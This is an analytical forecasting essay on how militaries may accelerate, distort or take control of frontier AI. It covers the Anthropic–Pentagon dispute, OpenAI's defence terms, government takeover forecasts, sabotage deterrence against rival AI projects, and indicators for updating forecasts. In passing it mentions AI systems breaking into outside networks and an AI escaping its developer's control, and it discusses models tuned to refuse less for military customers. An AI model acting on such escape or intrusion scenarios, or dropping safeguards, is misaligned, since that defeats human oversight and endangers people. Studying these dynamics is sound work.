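The majority's reasoning could affect how developers train models. The two disputed limits were contract terms, but the judges also relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude. A developer that wants military customers now has a reason to leave such restrictions out of its training, or to train a separate version without them.

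Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that armed forces face uncertainty when the supplier of a critical tool reserves control over lawful uses of it. His argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, even if Anthropic never intended sabotage. But the DoD was always free to switch, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so.

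The switch took about seven months. The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge* reported in March, citing Bloomberg, that Claude was the only AI system in the DoD's classified cloud. Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, said the DoD had signed contracts for classified use with seven other suppliers by 1 May, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

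Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Having several suppliers also strengthens the DoD's bargaining position, because it can now replace any developer that refuses a request.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. Both changes came before 1 January 2026, so neither counts here.

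OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. OpenAI published some of the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added a ban on domestic surveillance a few days later.

| Issue | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General permission | Most uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes", within stated limits |
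| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or DoD policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, cloud-only access, OpenAI's own safeguards and cleared staff |

OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker on paper than Anthropic's was, because it depends on law and DoD policy. The company says the contract fixes those rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes can't loosen the limit. The published excerpt gives a date for the DoD's directive on autonomous weapons, but not for its directives on intelligence. But OpenAI's enforcement is stronger than Anthropic's was, because OpenAI can run and update its own classifiers.

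In July OpenAI published general principles for government and national security work and applied them to its existing DoD contract. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) also repeated its three contractual restrictions, which bar mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The principles allow offensive military operations and don't rule out targeting. They require "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but not a human decision on every action. A weapon that chose targets within limits a commander set beforehand could satisfy the principles, although the DoD contract's restrictions might still exclude it.

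These terms apply to customers, not to the general model. In a June reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) said that its standards for commercial models were meant to stop them from helping with violence, persecution and mass domestic surveillance. It had said in February that it would not give the DoD models with the "guardrails off". If both statements are accurate, OpenAI has accepted military work without weakening its commercial model. Outsiders can test the commercial model, but not the version on classified networks.

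### What happened to Anthropic afterwards

The dispute resembles a natural experiment because Anthropic lost a military customer while its main rivals kept or gained one. If frontier developers depended on military business, Anthropic should have fallen behind.

There is little sign that the restrictions seriously hurt Anthropic's business. Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could cut its defence-related revenue by 50–100% and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Over 100 business customers contacted it with doubts, and one partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. But if "multiple billions" means $2 billion to $5 billion, the feared loss was only about 3% to 8% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in July. Anthropic also raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

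Government officials also continued to value Anthropic's models. In April Anthropic announced it would deploy Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and the court cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the DoD, had begun deploying it. Officials would have had little reason to do this if they thought Anthropic had fallen behind.

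User reports are less informative. Michael said that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok faster, but he had an interest in praising the replacements. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours' work on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features that GenAI.mil lacks, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

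Several other things could explain Anthropic's success:

- Demand for AI was growing quickly, so its revenue could have risen even if the dispute hurt it.
- Publicity about the dispute may have attracted customers who agreed with Anthropic.
- The March injunction blocked most of the sanctions within a month, so Anthropic never felt their full effect.
- Anthropic may have refused because it could afford to. A smaller developer might have given in.
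- Models take a long time to develop, so any harm to their quality might not have appeared by autumn.

The usual way to remove some of the effect of growing demand is to subtract a rival's growth from Anthropic's. But if Anthropic grew by 80% and OpenAI by 50% over the same months (invented numbers), losing the DoD would seem to have added 30 percentage points to Anthropic's growth, which is hard to believe. OpenAI is also a poor comparison because it gained some of the work that Anthropic lost.

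The case shows that a leading developer can lose the DoD's business and stay competitive for at least several months. This counts against the idea that developers must do what military customers want in order to survive. The case can't show whether the developers that kept their contracts changed their general models.

The threat of sanctions may matter more than the lost contract. Before February, a developer that refused a request seemed to risk at most about $100 million a year in DoD business. Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions could have cost at least 20 times as much. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the sanctions could discourage professional debate.

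Other companies will draw different lessons from the case depending on why the DoD acted. Judge Lin concluded that it was punishing public criticism. The D.C. Circuit instead traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal, in an April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Other developers may keep their limits but criticize the DoD less in public if Lin is right, and are more likely to give up the limits if the appeals court is right.

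### Whether military tuning stays separate

A developer has good reasons to keep military tuning in a separate version. Adjusting a finished base model costs far less than training a new one, and a school or a bank doesn't want a chatbot that rarely refuses. The DoD itself requested a special version with minimal refusals. When Claude refused the disease centre's prompts, Anthropic arranged access that suited the agency's work, and nothing in the court's account suggests that the company loosened the model for everyone.

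The strongest reason to expect some carry-over is that developers have to repeat the military tuning for each new model. Anthropic, for example, can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it. A developer trying to meet the DoD's 30-day target for new models might find it easier to build military requirements into the training that all versions share.

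Staff could spread the effects too. OpenAI has safety and alignment researchers with security clearances involved in its DoD work, and says they will help improve its systems over time. People who spend months removing unwanted refusals for soldiers may come to see refusals in general as a defect. Safety researchers could also bring the company's ordinary standards into the military version.

So far the evidence favours separation. The arguments for carry-over are plausible, but they rest on incentives and habits rather than a known case. The lack of a known case is only moderate evidence against carry-over, because outsiders would struggle to recognise one. If a general model began refusing less often, for example, the reason might be complaints from commercial customers, who also object to needless refusals, rather than anything to do with the DoD.

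Secrecy, security rules and staffing seem more likely than changes to a model's behaviour to affect a whole company. A company can run two versions of a model fairly easily, but it has only one group of senior managers and a limited number of leading researchers.

A military customer's demands count as distortion here only if they cause a lasting, noticeable change in a leading developer's general model or company-wide practices before transformative AI arrives. Reasonable rough estimates of the probability are 8% for changes in model behaviour or usage terms, 12% for changes in secrecy, security or staffing, and 4% for changes in research priorities. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.92 × 0.88 × 0.96, or about 22%. They would tend to occur together at a company that became heavily committed to defence work, so 20% is a better estimate.

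That is at the bottom of the 20% to 60% range from the historical cases. The Navy's choice of nuclear reactor shaped the design that everyone else bought, whereas AI developers can give the DoD its own version. A contract that required the same refusal behaviour in the commercial and military versions would remove that difference and justify at least doubling the 8%.

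## Whether states would take over or attack leading AI projects

A government that can't get what it wants from an AI developer by contract could take control of the developer's work, and a rival government that fears the result could try to sabotage that work. Either would affect the path to transformative AI far more than a contract clause about refusals would. So far the US government has not taken over any frontier developer, and most of the measures it adopted in 2026 are voluntary.

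### Degrees of control

The table orders the forms of state control from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What the government gains | Closest US measure by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary accord | Promises from companies | White House accord, September |
| Government testing | A look at models before release | Executive Order 14409, June |
| Compelled priority | Its orders come before other customers' | Threat against Anthropic, February |
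| Government-funded project with private partners | Power to start and stop training, and the finished model | None |
| Nationalisation | Ownership of the developer or its project | None |

Agreements and tests leave the company in charge, so they don't count as state control in this forecast. Orders under Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies fulfil government contracts ahead of other work, are a borderline case. A developer under such an order would still decide what to train next, unless the order required it to train a particular model and hand it over. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions didn't meet that exception, because Claude already existed.

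### What the United States has done so far

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. Besides the external auditor and the board committee, the accord calls for companies to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks during training and deployment, and for an internal team to check that the monitoring works, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

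The accord lets each company choose its own auditor and testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass very different audits. It gives the government no power over training. It also isn't a military measure, because people would worry about models breaking into outside systems even if no army wanted AI.

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the DoD's National Security Agency (NSA) a bigger role. The NSA's director uses classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. That release may come well before the public one, though Breaking Defense described the period as 30 days before publication.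 The order explicitly rules out a compulsory licence.

Much of this testing would probably have happened without the military. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to a civilian testing centre at the Commerce Department, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out. The NSA mainly adds secrecy, because outsiders can't check a threshold based on classified tests.

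The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order is voluntary in form but builds significant institutions. Congress could later make their use compulsory, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* mentions bills that would require some models to be evaluated before deployment. In late November, though, Broadband Breakfast still described the testing as voluntary. Even compulsory tests would give a government much less control than deciding what a company trains.

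The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is a task force with 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do. It is less of a state project than it sounds. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026). But it won't operate as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* lists its other leaders as Michael from the DoD and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office.

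In December 2025 Congress ordered the DoD to set up its own body for studying general AI, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, by April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to co-chair it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the law. The committee must forecast progress towards AGI, assess whether rivals are pursuing it, and work out how commanders could override such systems. These are clearly military tasks, but they concern adopting AI rather than building it. The committee must also estimate the money, staff and infrastructure the DoD would need, so its public report, due on 31 January 2027, could contain the first official case for a larger effort. The Super Intelligence Force's report should arrive at about the same time.

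Trump ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so official names have become a poor guide to what the government is doing. The DoD's main AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November but kept the same programmes (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*). The Justice Department's new Super Intelligence Task Force coordinates law enforcement (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

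### The case for a central project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went well beyond any of these measures by proposing an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project. That same year Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. By AGI he meant a system that could fit a decade of human progress on AI algorithms into less than a year. Neither project is visible yet, but Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed.

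Supporters of a state takeover argue that government laboratories may protect their work from foreign spies better than companies do, and that private developers may not build the military capabilities a government wants quickly enough. A single project could also pool chips and researchers that are now divided among competing developers. It might be safer in one respect, because fewer teams usually means less risk in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

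### The case against

Merging American developers would not end the race with China and could intensify it. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in racing to AGI: the rival may win, the race may cause a war, and humans may lose control of the resulting systems. A declared national project would give Beijing good reason to believe that Washington wants dominance, and to start its own project.

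A central project would also concentrate power. Anthropic was able to refuse the DoD's terms in February and then sue, which a government laboratory couldn't do. If that laboratory had no domestic competitor, the president would control the most capable AI in the country with few outside checks.

Government laboratories are far behind the leading companies in computing power and especially in talent. After a takeover, security rules might exclude foreign researchers, and others might resign rather than work for the state.

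Money is another obstacle. The $725 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026 is about two-thirds of the $1.1 trillion defence budget that officials were working on in October. But the government wouldn't have to match that spending if it coordinated existing companies and let them keep funding the work. Skill and money are therefore serious obstacles to a new government laboratory, but much smaller ones to a consortium.

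### A workshop on the government's role

The most careful public forecast of a takeover comes from a three-hour online workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. The organisers invited 26 of 82 candidates, and 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on US AI policy with experience at the DoD, the CIA, an intelligence research agency, a national laboratory, and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies.

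The workshop used the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Participants made private estimates, saw each other's estimates and reasons under pseudonyms, studied historical data, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. Unlike some older methods, the protocol doesn't push participants towards a consensus. The organisers averaged the final estimates.

The forecast concerned "AIR-10", an AI system that makes leading researchers ten times faster at improving algorithms. In principle, researchers could test for this by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which teams had used it. AIR-10 could well arrive before AI is transformative in the sense used here.

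Participants assumed that someone in the United States would build AIR-10 by the end of 2035, and estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first such system. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when development started and stopped, and also received the final model to use as it chose. If the president could halt a company's training run but the government never received the model, the project wouldn't count.

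The average estimate was 34%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants also gave a 90% interval for what a perfectly informed forecaster would say, and those intervals averaged 11% to 61%.

| Scenario | Probability | A reason for it | A reason against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government coordinates several laboratories | 14% | No need to pick a winner | Rival companies may cooperate badly |
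| One company signs a contract | 9% | Companies want to build AIR-10 anyway | Congress may be slow to pay |
| A government laboratory does all the work | 4% | The state could ban private AGI research and hire the staff | Government laboratories are far behind |
| Government takes over a project midway | 4% | A sudden disaster could demand fast action | Officials may not realise what a training run will produce |
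| Government legally compels one company | 3% | A military rival could make a breakthrough | Companies are already trying |

Participants thought the government would prefer arrangements that keep private talent willing to work, so they ranked the coercive options last. Several thought the government would be more likely to acquire a powerful system after a company had finished it than before.

The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five groups. The government led 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of important dual-use technologies, 63% of ambitious scientific projects, 78% of very expensive projects and 23% of AI developments. The 40% is close to the three in eight among Ruttan's cases and his two contrast cases. A statistical tool that weighted the groups equally gave 59% for AIR-10, with an interval of 21% to 88%.

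Eight participants raised their overall estimates because of this data. Those who named a group mentioned the very expensive projects most often, but that group is probably a poor guide to AI. Governments tend to lead such projects because nobody else can afford them, whereas technology companies are already paying for frontier AI.

The discussion barely changed people's estimates. Initial estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in final ones (R² = 0.9). R² would also be high if everyone had moved up by the same large amount, but individual changes were fairly small on average. People didn't become more certain either, as the average width of their intervals rose from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points.

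The 34% is therefore an average of forecasts from 11 people who continued to disagree, and a different 11 could easily have produced 20% or 45%. It also predates the US measures of 2026. The workshop's report quotes a forecast on the platform Metaculus that gave only a 13% chance of a government project developing transformative AI.

### When a takeover is military

Participants gave a 46% chance that, if a government-led project built AIR-10, the DoD or an intelligence agency would control it. Four of them argued that national security would be the main reason for such a project, so a security agency would be the natural choice to run it. One participant pointed out that the Department of Energy has more high-performance computing than the DoD and more experience with certain kinds of public-private partnership.

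Multiplying 34% by 46% gives about a 16% chance of a project under military or intelligence control. However, a project can have a military purpose even if a civilian agency controls it. For example, the Department of Energy, a civilian department that looks after the country's nuclear warheads, could run an AI project solely to stay ahead of the Chinese military.

| Step | Military | Government action of another kind |
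| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | The NSA looks for cyber weapons | The Commerce Department checks product safety |
| Compelled priority | The DoD needs a model for a war | Health officials need it in a pandemic |
| Central project | Leaders fear a rival's armed forces | Leaders want economic growth |
| Nationalisation | A developer refuses to serve the military | An AI system escapes its developer's control |
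| Sabotage | A state fears military defeat | A state wants to protect its own companies |

### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that states can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects. It called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

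Their argument starts from AI that speeds up AI research. They wrote, in a passage quoted in the workshop's report, that even a tenfold speed-up could "condense a decade of AI development into a year". The first state to build such AI might be able to disarm its rivals, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either outcome would harm its rivals, so they have a reason to stop the project early. They could start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb data centres. A government that expects such attacks has less reason to try to build the AI first.

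The threat works only if rivals are likely to notice the bid in time and able to stop it. Let d be the chance that a rival notices and attacks, and s the chance that the attack succeeds. If dominance is worth G more than the status quo and a failed bid costs K, the bid is worth making when

(1 − ds)G > dsK.

Deterrence therefore requires ds to be above G/(G + K). If G is 3 and K is 1, which are invented values, the bid must have more than a 75% chance of failing. A rival that notices and attacks with 70% probability, and succeeds 80% of the time, would stop 56% of bids, too few to deter them.

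The rival must also prefer attacking to waiting. Suppose it believes with probability b that the project would lead to dominance, and that an attack would prevent this with probability s. If it expects harm L from dominance and harm W from retaliation, attacking makes sense when b × s × L is greater than W. With s at 80%, a leader who puts b at 50% would attack if dominance were more than 2.5 times as harmful as retaliation. One who puts b at 5% would attack only if it were more than 25 times as harmful. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction can't convincingly threaten to attack.

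Finally, a state that holds back must be able to expect that nobody will attack it anyway. That requires states to be able to tell a bid for dominance from normal business. Companies routinely train larger models for commercial reasons, and it isn't obvious which training run would count as a bid for dominance.

Detection is the weakest part of the argument because a rival's AI is difficult to measure. Even a successful attack might achieve little, because developers can store copies of a model elsewhere and their researchers would still know how to build it. A rival may also prefer theft to sabotage, since a state that can copy a model has less reason to destroy it. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

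Escalation is a more serious objection. Rendall and colleagues warn that after a secret cyberattack, one side could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised, so both sides might expect to win a war. Supporters of deterrence could reply that states will be tempted to sabotage dangerous projects even without a formal doctrine, and that clear rules would make mistakes less likely. That is a good reason to discuss limits with Beijing, but it doesn't show that the threats would deter anyone.

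The US government takes sabotage seriously. The law that created the DoD's steering committee also requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by rival states, according to Lawfare. Such guidance is a sensible precaution and is little evidence that a rival is planning an attack. If developers follow it, the fear of sabotage could make their work more secretive even if no attack comes.

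### How likely a takeover or an attack is

A reasonable estimate is a 15% chance that the US government takes control of a leading project before transformative AI arrives. This is closer to the 13% on Metaculus than to the workshop's 34%, because in 2026 the administration repeatedly chose voluntary measures, even after AI systems had broken into outside networks. If transformative AI comes soon, the government may also have too little time to organise a project. The estimate shouldn't be much lower, because a military shock could change policy within weeks, and because it includes takeovers after a model is finished, which the workshop's definition left out.

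Such a takeover might have happened without any military demand for AI, for example after an accident. If the chance of that is 40%, military influence accounts for about 9 of the 15 percentage points. A Chinese takeover of a frontier developer for military reasons might add another point. The total is roughly 10%, half the 20% upper bound from the historical cases.

Sabotage is less likely to matter. The chance that a state seriously damages a leading project for military reasons might be 6%, but most such attacks wouldn't delay transformative AI by half a year. If the runner-up is four months behind, destroying the leader's computers causes a delay of about four months. To cause a longer delay, an attacker would have to hit several developers at once, or the chips and power they all depend on. If one attack in four did that, the chance of a delay of at least half a year would be 1.5%. A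 central project would make such a delay more likely, because it would give a rival a stronger reason to attack and leave no close runner-up.

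## Choosing indicators of military influence

A forecaster who gives military state control a 10% chance in December 2026 should know in advance what would justify 5% or 30% a year later. An indicator is an observable quantity or event that should change such a forecast. The easiest data to collect, such as lobbying totals and contract announcements, are mostly weak evidence that armed forces are changing frontier AI. Legal orders and ownership records are stronger evidence, but mainly of state control.

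### What makes an indicator useful

A useful indicator would differ between a world where the military shapes AI and one where it doesn't. The number of soldiers who use chatbots is a poor indicator, because military office staff would adopt chatbots in either world.

An indicator should also change early enough for a forecast to be useful. Nationalising a developer would settle the question of state control, so a forecast would no longer be needed. An order that puts the government ahead of the developer's other customers might come months earlier.

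When a source is published regularly, a forecaster can compare the same kind of information over time. The court order that described Claude Gov was unusually informative, but it exists only because Anthropic sued, and there may never be another. Lobbying reports are less informative, but companies file them every quarter.

An indicator should also be hard to manipulate. A firm that wants influence can cut its lobbying and give the money to something the president cares about. According to Mother Jones' *Defense contractors are pouring millions Into Donald Trump's vanity projects* (2026), seven large contractors have put up more than $40 million for causes such as the White House ballroom and a military parade. Lobbying totals don't include this money. No evidence has emerged that any of the contractors won a contract in explicit exchange for it.

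### Likelihood ratios

To update on an observation, a forecaster turns the forecast into odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio, which is the observation's probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the forecast for a claim is 30%, and an observation is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The old odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 3 gives new odds of about 1.29, which is a probability of 1.29/(1 + 1.29), or about 56%. The same observation would raise a forecast of 5% to only about 14%.

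If the observation doesn't appear, the forecast should fall. Suppose it had a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The likelihood ratio for its absence is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5, which lowers a 30% forecast to about 18%. If forecasters update only when such observations appear, their forecasts will drift upwards over time.

Nobody has the data to calculate these likelihood ratios for AI, so forecasters have to estimate them by judgment. The usual mistake is to consider only how likely an indicator is if the claim is true. For example, GenAI.mil might be 90% likely to reach 2.5 million users if the military is shaping AI and 85% likely if it isn't. The ratio would then be only 1.06, so reaching that number would be very weak evidence for the claim.

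Forecasters can multiply the ratios of several observations only if, within each world, one observation doesn't make another more likely. Two independent observations with a ratio of 3 would raise a probability of 30% to 79%. If the second merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 56%, where the first observation put it. News about military AI often repeats earlier evidence in this way. For example, *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza) gives the same contract totals as a Brookings piece because the same researchers wrote both. A forecaster who updated on each would count one dataset twice.

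### Acceleration: revenue and computing power

The most direct measure of military money is its share of a developer's revenue. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts provide less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, so the military share must be even smaller. Anthropic's share is a poor guide to OpenAI's or xAI's because Anthropic has lost the DoD as a customer. Google's share wouldn't help much either, because its advertising revenue is so large that even a large military contract would be a small part of the total.

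A 10% share of revenue is a convenient threshold because American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose if a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, and they treat the federal government as one customer. The DoD's share could be well below 10% and still matter, but a forecaster might not find out about a share that small.

Ownership of computing power is easier to follow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That leaves at most 29% for everyone else, including all armed forces, although the data doesn't cover every chip. The figures are also published at least a quarter late.

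Ownership of computing clusters can be a misleading indicator because the owner isn't always the user. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many systems are available remotely. The DoD can rent computers from Amazon, and private companies would own the data centres planned for Army land. Military ownership of a cluster also doesn't clearly show that the military is speeding up AI development, because the cluster could take scarce chips away from frontier developers.

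The best sign that rivalry is accelerating AI development is still a government that blocks an agreed pause for military reasons. This acceleration would not show up in data on revenue or chips.

### Distortion: models, papers and people

A wide gap between military and public models suggests that developers are keeping military tuning in a separate version, which is evidence against distortion of the public model. Distortion would make the public model more like the military one.

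Anyone can check for this by giving each new public model the same set of prompts. Half could concern military subjects and half other sensitive subjects, such as medicine. If the refusal rate drops equally for both halves, complaints from commercial customers are a likely cause. If it drops from 40% to 20% for military subjects and doesn't change for the rest, a military customer is a more plausible cause.

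A sudden fall in publication can be a sign of secret military work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb. Fission had few commercial uses that could have explained the silence. AI companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, so a similar fall in AI publication today would be much weaker evidence of military work.

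A comparison company helps separate the two causes. Suppose a developer with defence contracts goes from 100 papers a year to 60, while one without such contracts goes from 80 to 60. The second company's fall of 25% suggests that the first would have published about 75 papers without the contracts. That leaves an unexplained fall of 15 papers, or 20% of the expected number. The comparison works better if the forecaster counts papers by topic, because military secrecy should affect some subjects more than others.

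Security clearances are most informative when counted among the people who train or test general models, because engineers who install a model on a classified network need clearances even if the military has no influence on the general model. Job adverts and company statements provide some evidence of this number, but a company can advertise ten cleared posts and fill two. The Army's recruitment of technology executives is more visible but less informative, since a few executives are weak evidence about what research teams do. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes how the Army swore in four executives, including Meta's Andrew Bosworth and Palantir's Shyam Sankar.

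A more basic problem with lobbying is that it measures companies' attempts to influence the government, rather than the military's influence on companies. The same is true of the movement of people from technology firms into the DoD. Lobbying could still show that a developer has come to depend on military business, but only if the forecaster separates defence lobbying from lobbying on other subjects. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists did this for nine AI firms and found that their defence lobbying had grown from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade.

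Frontier developers' total lobbying spending mostly reflects concerns other than military AI. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 lobbying on subjects that included export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Totals also depend on the accounting method. The watchdog POGO put third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the headline figures in their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to the companies' use of two accounting methods. A forecaster who switched from the lower total to the higher one would record a 30% increase even if spending had not changed.

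### State control: legal powers and ownership

Compulsory orders are the best early indicator of state control. The most forceful order of 2026 came in June, when the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mint reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply, and that the department later lifted the restrictions.

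The order was an exception to the administration's preference for voluntary measures, but it wasn't state control, because the government didn't acquire the models or decide what Anthropic would train next. Officials worried about criminal hackers might have issued the same order. If such an order is 25% more likely in a world heading for military state control, it raises the estimate from 10% to about 12%, a change well within the estimate's margin of error. An order to train a particular model and hand it over would justify a far bigger change.

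Share ownership is a useful indicator only where shares bring control. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *S-1*, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters and an independent trust elects most of the board. The government therefore couldn't take control of Anthropic by buying shares on the market, and any takeover would probably start with a legal order. At any developer, a special government share with a veto over training runs would be a clear warning.

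State AI projects show up in government budgets. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker from a Washington think tank, finds that governments announced more AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Infrastructure accounts for 59% of the projects it follows, and efforts to develop or adapt general models for 32%. A government can back such projects for purely economic reasons, so the indicator to watch is whether a defence ministry pays to train a frontier model and decides how to use it.

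### The indicators in one table

The thresholds and likelihood ratios below are rough judgments, and each ratio applies to the claim in the first column. Writing both down before the next reading helps, because it is tempting to move a threshold afterwards.

| Claim | Indicator | Data source and lag | Latest reading | Reading that should move the forecast | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
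| Acceleration | Military share of revenue | Company accounts, 1–3 months | Anthropic: under 1% from all government agencies | 10% at a leading developer | 4 |
| Acceleration | Military share of AI computing power | Epoch AI, 3 months or more | Five technology companies own 71% | Armed forces own 5% | 2 |
| Acceleration | Refusal to allow a slowdown | Official statements, days | No agreed pause to refuse | Government blocks an agreed pause, citing a rival's forces | 10 |
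| Distortion | Public models becoming more like military ones | Prompt tests, days; court and contract records, months or years | Claude Gov had fewer safeguards than commercial Claude | Refusals halve on military subjects only | 3 |
| Distortion | Contract terms that bind the public model | Published contracts, months or years | OpenAI's published terms cover the DoD's use | Any such term at a leading developer | 5 |
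| Distortion | Unexplained fall in publication | Databases of papers, months | Needs a baseline count | 30% below the expected number for a year | 1.5 |
| Distortion | Researchers with clearances | Job adverts and company statements, irregular | OpenAI uses some on DoD work | 10% of those who train general models | 2 |
| Distortion | Defence lobbying | Quarterly filings, 3 weeks | AI-focused defence firms: over $10 million in nine months | Defence doubles as a share of a frontier developer's lobbying | 1.2 |
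| State control | Compulsory powers | Government notices, courts and company filings, days to months | Export restrictions in June, since lifted | Order to train a model and hand it over | 10 |
| State control | Government shares or vetoes | Company filings, days to months | Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of votes under its share plan | Veto over training runs | 5 |
| State control | Military-run frontier training | Spending laws and contracts, months | None known | Congress pays for a project | 8 |

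Several of these indicators would move together. A single huge contract could raise the military's share of revenue, the number of cleared researchers and the amount of defence lobbying. A forecaster should then use the largest likelihood ratio for each claim, perhaps increased slightly, instead of multiplying them all.

### False signals

Companies and agencies can make military AI appear to grow by renaming what they already do. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, which uses data from the non-profit OpenSecrets, attributes part of the early rise in AI lobbying to companies that rebranded existing analytics, automation and targeting systems. Established arms makers have since added AI to their filings about ships, aircraft and missile defence.

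Renaming can also hide growth. Now that the official term is "super intelligence", a search of contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" would find fewer matches from late 2026 even if nothing else changed. To avoid both errors, a forecaster can track a fixed list of programmes and companies, whatever they are called.

Announcements are another source of false signals, because many of them never lead to spending. Even an act of Congress may not provide money. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* points out that the annual defence policy bill sets policy and authorises spending levels, but a separate law has to supply the funds. The gap between promised and committed money has also widened. In the contract data collected by Dawson and colleagues, agencies had obligated about 15% of potential value in 2024 and 8% in 2026, though newer contracts probably explain part of the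 fall.

Even actual spending may be a poor indicator for this forecast because of which companies receive it. Dawson and colleagues list Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the vendors that dominate total contract value. None of them trains frontier models, although some of their work may use models from frontier developers.

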